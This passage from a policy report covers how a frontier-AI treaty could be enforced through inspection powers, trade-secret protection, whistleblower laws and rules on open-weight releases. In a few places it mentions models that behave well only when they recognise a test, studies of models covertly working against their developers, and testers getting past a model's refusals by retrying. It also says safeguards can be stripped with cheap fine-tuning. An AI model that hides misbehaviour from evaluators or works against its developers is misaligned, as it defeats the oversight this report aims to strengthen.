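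Under these rules, OpenAI would have filed its first notice about the Hugging Face incident by 21 July. In the Medicare case, Australia would have heard no later than 2 September, allowing one day for OpenAI to report and another for the American authority to pass the notice on. If OpenAI had learned of the incident at the start of August, Australia would have heard more than five weeks earlier than it did.

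## Inspection powers and the protection of company secrets

Companies write their own training notices, chip register entries and incident reports, so the authority needs a way to check them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was able to limit outside investigators to 18 days of activity because they were there at its invitation. Inspectors with legal powers could have insisted on seeing the irregular activity from May as well. But inspectors with full access to a frontier developer's files could also pass its secrets to a competitor or a foreign government. Companies and states are unlikely to accept strong inspection powers unless the same law protects the confidentiality of what inspectors see.

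### What an inspector needs at the door

Without a national law, an inspector from the treaty body who enters a data centre in Ohio without permission is trespassing, and a guard can lawfully turn her away. The implementing statute must give inspectors a right of entry and say what happens if an owner refuses.

In many countries, inspectors need a warrant to enter a company's site without the owner's consent. The US Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that this applies to workplace safety inspectors, although a judge can issue the warrant simply because the site's turn has come under a neutral inspection plan. Routine AI inspections could work the same way. A warrant for a visit based on suspicion would be harder to get, because the evidence may come from a foreign intelligence service that won't show it to an American judge.

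The EU dealt with part of this problem in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave the AI Office a power of entry. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If a company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the decision to inspect was lawful. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared the draft powers to those in competition law, under which the Commission has searched company offices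 for decades.

The article is too narrow to serve as a template for a treaty. It covers AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines, but not the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists further exclusions, including systems used for law enforcement. The article also covers only the EU premises of companies that make, supply or use the AI system. A cloud company that only rents out chips would usually fall outside it, although its building is where an inspector would look for a hidden training run.

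Inspectors learn little from entering a data centre, because racks of chips look the same whatever they are computing. The law must therefore require staff to log inspectors in, explain the records and answer questions. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but a company can delete training logs in seconds, so the duty to preserve them should begin automatically when the company learns of an inspection, and should suspend any routine deletion. Obstruction must also be an offence in itself, because the authority may never be able to prove what missing logs contained. Australia's chemical weapons act (Australian Government, 1994) has separate offences for interfering with monitoring equipment and for making false or misleading statements.

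The simplest arrangement is to give these powers to officers of the national authority, who bring the international inspectors with them. If an American company refuses access, an American officer applies for the warrant, and no foreign official has to use force on American soil. India's chemical weapons bill, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, made the National Authority responsible for coordinating OPCW inspections.

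### From document requests to surprise visits

| Method | What the inspector gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document request | Files that the company selects | The company can leave things out |
| Model test | Use of the model, perhaps with its weights and code | Reveals little about where and how the company trained it |
| Outside audit | Records and interviews over several weeks | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
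| Routine visit | Chips, logs and staff at a declared site | The company has time to prepare |
| Challenge inspection | Entry at short notice to any suspected site | A government must openly accuse another |

The EU's AI Office began with documents, sending its first formal requests for information in the last week of August 2026, about three weeks after it gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

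Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Requests about general-purpose models fall under a different article, which also lets the Commission fine a company for not answering. The stricter rule probably applies here, but a treaty statute should avoid the doubt by making every request compulsory.

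The EU's power to test models is broader than its power to enter buildings. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check the developer's compliance when documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, up to the same level of access as the developer's own employees. Evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal state during a test, which may help them find out whether it behaves well only because it recognises the test.

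A test is worthless if the company supplies a different model from the one it trains or sells. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. They caution that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Its new law requires an audit every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, so a company with a lax safety framework could still pass.

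The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains. But the company redacts the audit report before publishing it. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, even though the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. A treaty body that relied on these audits would therefore see only what the company had not redacted.

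Some companies already admit outside evaluators voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic gave office space, computers and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which resident examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners have statutory powers, and a bank can't decide which of its records they may read.

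OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can have the evidence behind a conclusion removed. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

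Another weakness is that an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient if it wants next year's contract. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluations by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Illinois prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. A treaty could go further by having developers pay into a fund that the national authority uses to hire auditors.

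Visits to data centres can be less intrusive than audits. Suppose an operator has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 5 percent of them elsewhere. An inspector who picks 59 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

If only 1 percent were missing, she would need to check 299. In either case she can finish in a day or two without reading any code, provided that the operator has no say in which chips she checks. Sampling can't reveal chips that the operator never registered, which is one reason for challenge inspections.

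The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. While they wait, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, which might reveal an attempt to remove drums of nerve agent but not the transfer of an AI model over a network. No party is known to have requested such an inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, probably in part because a request is a public accusation.

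The MIRI draft would require access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Under the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access in states that accept it, inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. An operator couldn't remove 10,000 chips in 24 hours without leaving traces, but it could stop a training run, wipe the logs and start something harmless within minutes. The deadline therefore has to be combined with the automatic duty to preserve records and with copies of the logs that the operator can't alter.

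### What an inspector needs to copy

A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors rarely need a copy of the weights. They can instead compute a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a string of perhaps 32 bytes that changes if even one parameter changes, and use it later to check that the company is still running the model they tested.

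| Secret | Harm if it leaks | What the inspector does | What may leave the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Others can run and retrain the model | Tests the model | Test results and a fingerprint |
| Training code | Competitors learn the developer's methods | Reads it and re-runs parts | A fingerprint and findings |
| Training data | Competitors reuse it, and personal data may become public | Checks totals and samples | Totals and a fingerprint |
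| Chip locations and serial numbers | Saboteurs and thieves learn where to go | Compares chips with the register | The full list |
| Customer names | Competitors can guess at research plans | Traces large training runs | A code, with the name held by the national authority |

The chip list is the only item in the table that has to leave the site in full. The MIRI draft would go much further and give the treaty body all the training code and data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and accept that risk to prevent superintelligence. A treaty with more modest aims couldn't easily justify the risk, and even under a strict one, inspectors could do most of the checking on site.

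### How chemical and nuclear inspectors handle secrets

Chemical companies had similar fears in the 1980s and helped shape the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under these rules, a state that receives a challenge inspection can use "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way, and it can't use these measures to hide a violation.

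The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state log off its computers to protect confidential information. This is reasonable at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in tanks and pipes, but it would ruin an AI inspection at a data centre, where the evidence is on the computers. An AI treaty should allow operators to cover the screens of unrelated customers but never to switch off the systems under inspection.

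The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* governs how the organisation collects and handles confidential information. Inspectors may request only what they need and may not record information unrelated to compliance. The organisation classifies documents, restricts them to staff who need to know, and can leave plans and photographs locked up at the inspected facility. A state learns at least 30 days in advance which staff will get access to confidential information about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. OPCW (2008) gives two main criteria for grading sensitivity: the damage that disclosure could do to a state, company or person, and the selective advantage it could give to someone else. Under the second criterion, a list of failed experiments could be highly sensitive because it would save a competitor months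 of work.

The IAEA has long let states keep especially sensitive design information on their own premises, where inspectors can consult it. It also inspects factories that enrich uranium in centrifuges, whose design is a commercial secret and would also help others make material for a bomb. In the early 1980s the countries with this technology agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, which gave the operator time to hide design details but not to rearrange the pipes. This arrangement is probably the best precedent for AI, because in both cases it would be dangerous for the secret to leak.

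Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, provides a basic definition of the secrets to protect. It covers information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training code normally qualify. Article 39 does not entitle a company to withhold such information from a regulator. Its rule on data submitted to governments requires states to protect the data against unfair commercial use, but it covers only undisclosed test data for new medicines and farm chemicals. A frontier AI treaty would have to extend this protection to everything a developer gives to inspectors.

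### Rules for the authority itself

Each implementing statute needs the same basic secrecy rules, because a developer's information will be only as safe as it is in the least careful country that receives it. The OPCW's rules on classification, need-to-know access and on-site review could carry over with few changes. The AI Act's confidentiality article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, also requires authorities to protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion is the better protection, because stored data can be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and an AI authority would be at least as attractive a target. It should keep any code or weights it must hold on machines with no network connection.

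The Commission can require a developer to switch off access logs that would track the Commission's evaluators, so that the company can't learn the test questions and train its model to pass. But the same logs help a company notice that someone is stealing its weights. When the rule was still a draft, the trade association CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) asked for better protection of model integrity and security. A compromise would be to keep two logs, with the developer's recording who connected, when, and how much data left the building, and a sealed one kept by the authority also recording the questions.

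A ban on reuse should prevent an authority from passing what it learns to a ministry that subsidises a national competitor, to a military laboratory or to the tax office, but it needs an exception for the treaty body. Article 75a of the AI Act limits the use of information collected under it to the Act's purposes, and Article 78 provides for sharing secrets with regulators in other countries but does not mention international organisations. Under the current wording, the AI Office probably could not send inspection findings to a treaty body.

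### A training declaration on its way to the treaty body

Suppose a Canadian developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 H100 chips. At the chip speed used for the MIRI thresholds, the run should take 47 days, or about 56 million chip-hours.

| Information | Stays with the developer | Canadian authority | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | | Yes | Code only |
| Address of the data centre and chip serial numbers | | Yes | Yes |
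| Dates, FLOP and chip-hours | | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and training methods | Yes, for reading on site | Written findings | Confirmation of the check |
| Code, data and weights | Yes, for reading and testing on site | Fingerprints | Fingerprints |

The developer marks each field with a level of sensitivity and gives a reason. Two officers of the Canadian authority visit the company and read the code on a computer without a network connection. They check that it matches the declaration, record its fingerprint and take no copy. The authority then issues a run number, replaces the developer's name with an identifier and forwards the rest to the treaty body. Only the treaty body's staff responsible for that run can open the file, and the system records each time they do.

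When the run ends, the treaty body adds up the chip-hours that compute operators have reported under the run number and finds 70 million instead of 56 million. The extra 14 million would be enough for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. The developer explains that hardware faults forced it to repeat part of the run. Its logs would prove this, but they also reveal a new training method, so the Canadian officers read them on site with an inspector from the treaty body. They report how many chip-hours the faults account for without describing the method. The treaty body gets the information it needs without receiving the weights, the code or the company's name.

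### When an inspector leaks

A Canadian officer who sold that training method would face prosecution in Canada if the statute made the leak a crime. An international inspector might not, because staff of international organisations normally have immunity from national courts for their official work. Under the OPCW's annex, the director-general must discipline staff who leak and may waive their immunity in serious cases. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. A commission can consider confidentiality disputes between a state and the organisation, but a company has no right to bring a case there itself.

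These terms may have been tolerable for chemical recipes, but the compute for the Canadian run alone would cost about $112 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a leaked model could also arm criminals. A frontier AI treaty should require the treaty body to waive immunity whenever a national prosecutor presents credible evidence of a deliberate leak, and each state should make such leaks a crime for its own citizens wherever they work. The inspected state should compensate the company promptly, then recover the money from a fund that all parties pay into. The company would still have to show that the leak came from an inspection rather than from one of its own employees, and the access logs would often be the only evidence.

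### Who decides a disputed claim

The fear that inspectors will spy has a basis in history. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. American and Chinese laboratories would have the same worry about inspectors from each other's countries. States can reduce the risk by rejecting individual inspectors in advance, as they can under the chemical weapons treaty, and by keeping model weights and code on site.

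Secrecy can also defeat an inspection entirely. In early 2012, the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. Iran refused, saying the site was military. When the agency's director-general finally entered the building in September 2015, he found it empty and saw signs of recent renovation. With AI, secrets and evidence overlap even more. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with past evaluations who said that information that laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Under Anthropic's agreement, for example, METR can't see the model's architecture, although some architectures make it harder to monitor how a model reasons.

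Obstruction seems a greater danger to a treaty than leaks. On-site review and fingerprints can prevent most leaks, but nothing can replace evidence that inspectors never saw. The outcome then depends on who rules on disputed confidentiality claims. In Illinois, the developer decides what to redact and only has to justify the redactions in the published report. In Anthropic's scheme, the company also decides, within agreed categories, but the evaluator can object in public. In EU proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company doesn't. If the Commission then wants to disclose a document, the company has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the document.

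Those two weeks are reasonable for paperwork but too long during a training run, because the Canadian developer's chips would perform another 6 × 10^25 operations in that time. A national authority also shouldn't make the final decision about its own country's leading company, and many states wouldn't trust a treaty body in which their rivals have a vote.

Under a workable rule, a claim of secrecy would never prevent inspectors from reading a document on site, though it could limit who reads it and what they write down. If the developer objected to a document leaving the building, the inspectors would seal it there, and a panel of three technical experts with security clearance would decide within 72 hours whether they could take it. The developer and the treaty body would each choose one expert from a list agreed in advance, and those two would choose the third. If the developer refused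 to let inspectors read the document, or ignored the panel's decision, the national authority would have to halt the training run until the developer complied.

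## Protecting employees who report violations

In the Canadian example, inspectors accepted that hardware faults explained 14 million extra chip-hours because the developer's logs supported the claim. If someone had edited the logs, the engineers who ran the chips would probably know. Employees may also know that the company repeated a dangerous-capability test until the result was acceptable, then reported only that result. They may know that a cloud customer abroad is really the developer's own shell company. Some will have worked with chips that the operator never registered.

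Many people usually have to know about a large training run. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the technical report for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Suppose 200 people know of a forbidden run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting a violation to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one person reports it falls to about 18 percent. A company could get the same result by telling only 20 people about the violation, but it would struggle to train a frontier model with so few. Frightening the staff is easier, since one well-known dismissal may be enough.

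### The OpenAI exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the dispute. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, so they did not help these employees, who feared risks that were not yet illegal.

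A treaty would outlaw some of those risks, such as an unapproved training run above the threshold. It would do less to protect an employee worried about a model that complies with every rule.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated to the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so much depends on which side has the burden of proof.

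### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw). The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Connecticut's comprehensive AI law dates from 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is still a bill. Its sponsor, Senator Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

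| Element | California SB 53 | EU directive | US Senate bill | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending | In force since October 2026 |
| Who | Employees, but only certain safety staff for dangers that break no law | Workers, contractors, managers, shareholders, suppliers' staff, former staff, applicants | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, with the same limit as California |
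| What | Breaches of law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, neglect of a substantial and specific danger, security lapses | Breaches of law, or danger from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company who can act | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies, sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company who can act | Public bodies for breaches, unspecified for dangers |
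| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause |
| Proof | Employer must rebut once the employee shows a link | Employer must show another reason | As in California | No special rule |
| Remedies | Damages, injunction, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Attorney general can seek a penalty and an injunction |
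| Anonymity | Internal channel at large developers | Identity confidential, anonymous reports optional for states | No provision | Internal channel at large developers by January 2027 |
| Contracts | Developer may not use one to prevent a protected report | Cannot waive rights | Cannot waive rights or force arbitration first | Bans terms that permit retaliation |

Contractors are the most obvious omission in the state laws. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that frontier companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections. An outside tester whose bad results disappeared from a report would therefore have no claim under the act. SB 53 also does not protect relatives from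 reprisals at work, as the EU directive does. Spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, so a company could punish one for what the other reported.

Under SB 53, employees must also make a difficult estimate before they report a danger that breaks no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident of one of a few specified kinds. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers serious harm to one person. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can make such a report, and a court may have to decide whether that includes the security team. The Senate bill has no casualty threshold and covers lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model, so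 an employee could report weak security before a theft.

The law should set the same standard of belief for employees' reports through every channel. SB 53 lets safety staff use the anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from reprisals only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. An employee with an honest but weakly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim if the company fired her. LawAI adds that the act doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report.

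California's rule on proof is a good model. The employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also block the dismissal while the case continues. The judge need only find reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. It may help more than damages awarded years later, when the training run is long over.

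The official fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. California's labour commissioner can impose up to $10,000, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) allows $1,000 per violation. Both states class a developer as large at $500 million in annual revenue, which is about $1,000 a minute.

Another weakness of Connecticut's act is that it only prohibits developers from having or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that allows them to retaliate. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* summarizes this as a ban on retaliation, but a company with no such rule could fire an employee for reporting a violation and argue that it had complied. The act also lacks California's express ban on contracts that prevent reporting. A treaty statute should prohibit retaliation itself and void any contract clause against protected reports, including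 clauses in agreements that former employees have already signed.

American protections may also change soon. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a federal package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed it without the whistleblower bill, employees in California might lose SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

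### What the MIRI draft adds

Article X(2) of the MIRI draft protects anyone who gives a party or the treaty body credible information, in good faith, about an actual, attempted or planned violation. The protection covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, as well as family members and close associates who help or are at risk. Banned reprisals include dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits, prosecution, imprisonment and cancelled visas. Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot limit protected reports. The treaty body must run a secure channel that accepts anonymous reports, and states must set up domestic channels that connect to it. Parties must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and safe transit.

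The asylum clause has precedents. A 1949 American law let in up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention may need a supplement to make clear that reporting an AI violation can qualify someone for asylum. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

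Another paragraph of Article X undermines this protection by requiring the treaty body to give the United States and China everything relevant to compliance, without filtering or withholding anything. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese run would have to hope that the duty to protect her identity took precedence. Even without her name, her report might identify her through details that only a few people knew. The treaty should state that the duty to share information never covers a whistleblower's identity, and the treaty body should rewrite each report to remove identifying details before any government sees it.

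Article X(2) also doesn't cover burden of proof or compensation, so national laws would have to set rules for both. "Good faith" is a poor test because it lets employers attack the person's motives, and an engineer who resents her manager can still be right about a hidden data centre. Under the EU directive, the test is whether the person had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, regardless of motive.

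The UN Convention against Corruption, which has more than 190 parties, requires much less. Under Article 33, each state "shall consider" measures to protect people who report corruption to the authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A government can consider a whistleblower law, reject it and remain in compliance. Article 32 does require states to take appropriate measures, within their means, to protect witnesses. But witnesses testify once there is a case, and the authorities may never open a case about a hidden training run unless somebody first reports it. An AI treaty that copied Article 33 would let each government decide whether to protect people who report violations, even if that government might be hiding violations itself.

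### One engineer and three countries

Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Suppose an engineer in Germany works for a Californian developer and learns that it is training a model in Malaysia without approval. She reports it to the treaty body, and the company fires her. All three countries have joined the treaty, but their whistleblower laws are the same as today's.

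German law probably gives her the best chance of protection. Under EU rules, her contract can be governed by Californian law, but this cannot remove the mandatory protections of the country where she normally works. But the EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports to employers, national authorities and EU bodies, not reports to a treaty body. The training run also might not breach EU law if the company never intended to offer the model in Europe.

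According to LawAI, SB 53 applies only if California law governs the engineer's contract. Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists an international body among the permitted recipients. The Senate bill also doesn't say that it applies to people working abroad, and American courts normally require Congress to say so. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to apply the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, to an Argentine who worked for an American company's South American subsidiaries. Malaysia's whistleblower law protects reports to Malaysian enforcement agencies. The engineer could therefore have given the treaty body the information it needed and still had no claim in any of the three countries.

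Her employer might also sue her. American trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, in order to report a suspected crime or other violation. The law doesn't mention international organisations. EU law has a broader exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, but that would not stop a lawsuit in California.

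An employee who reports a training run that violates the treaty could go to prison if the run belongs to a military project. The EU directive does not change the law on classified information, and the Senate bill protects only a "lawful act". In China, giving state secrets to an organisation abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison, and up to life in serious cases. Israel sentenced Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, to 18 years in prison after he described its secret weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986.

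To protect an engineer who reports a violation, every implementing statute would have to name the treaty body as a permitted recipient of such reports. She should be able to rely on the law of the country where she works, where her employer is based or where the training run takes place, whichever protects her best. She would also need immunity from civil and criminal secrecy laws. Governments won't grant immunity for revealing everything in a military laboratory, but they could grant it for a short list of facts, such as the location, dates and size of a training run, who ordered it, and the results of required safety tests. If the treaty already obliges the state to declare those facts, the state has little basis for punishing someone who reveals them to the treaty body.

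### False reports and dangerous leaks

A competitor or a hostile government could falsely report a hidden data centre. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, so false reports could use up inspections needed elsewhere. Before inspecting, the treaty body should check a report against the chip register, customer bookings and electricity records. A genuine insider can usually supply something to check, such as serial numbers or the name of a shell company. As under the EU directive, states should penalise people who knowingly report false information, but not those who make an honest mistake. They can't easily punish an anonymous liar, so an anonymous report with no supporting evidence should not be enough for an inspection.

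A true report can be dangerous if it contains model weights or a method for making a pathogen. Whoever runs the reporting channel should therefore ask employees to describe the violation and say where the evidence is, and tell them not to send the weights. The national authority can then order the company to preserve the files, and its inspectors can read them on site. This also protects the employee, because copying thousands of files might be a crime even where reporting their contents is legal.

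If the authority does not act on her report, an employee may want to go to the press. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The EU directive protects it when danger is imminent or when the authorities have failed to act within three months, or six in justified cases. But three months is almost twice as long as the 47-day Canadian training run. For an ongoing run, a statute could shorten the wait to 14 days and protect her if she reveals that the run exists, where it is and who is responsible. It should not protect the publication of weights or hazardous instructions, because nobody could recall them.

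## Publishing model weights

Many developers publish their models' weights. In an open-weight release, the developer uploads the trained parameters to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and anyone can download them, run the model and retrain it. Most of the duties described so far assume that the developer controls the model, so they need changing for open-weight models.

### What changes on release

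A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, ban those who abuse it, fix weak safeguards and switch the model off. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users of a published model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a little more training can reverse this. Extra training isn't always needed. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

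Deleting the original file does little once others have copied it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

Published weights also become available in every country at once. A national authority can order a company to stop serving a closed model to its citizens, but it can't do much about a file they have already downloaded. If 40 countries prohibit publishing a model's weights and one allows it, people in all 41 can get them.

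### How far open models trail

The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results. That gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. American releases include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, which are much smaller. The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

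AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though neither faced active defenders. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

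The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Half a year gives hospitals and power companies little time to prepare.

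### How current laws treat release

The EU AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights.

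The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover people who modify a model. A modifier usually becomes the model's provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier would become a provider at about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $3.7 million at the chip speed and rent assumed earlier. Training the model on 10 million tokens to stop it refusing requests would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of that threshold. The test therefore covers companies that substantially improve a model but not someone who only removes its safeguards.

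California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It treats making a frontier model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the weights. According to CSIS, California and New York put duties only on developers, and Illinois doesn't regulate hosting sites either. The shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered modified versions of a model only if they were under the developer's control, which excluded downloaded copies.

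The three states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP also excludes most open models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

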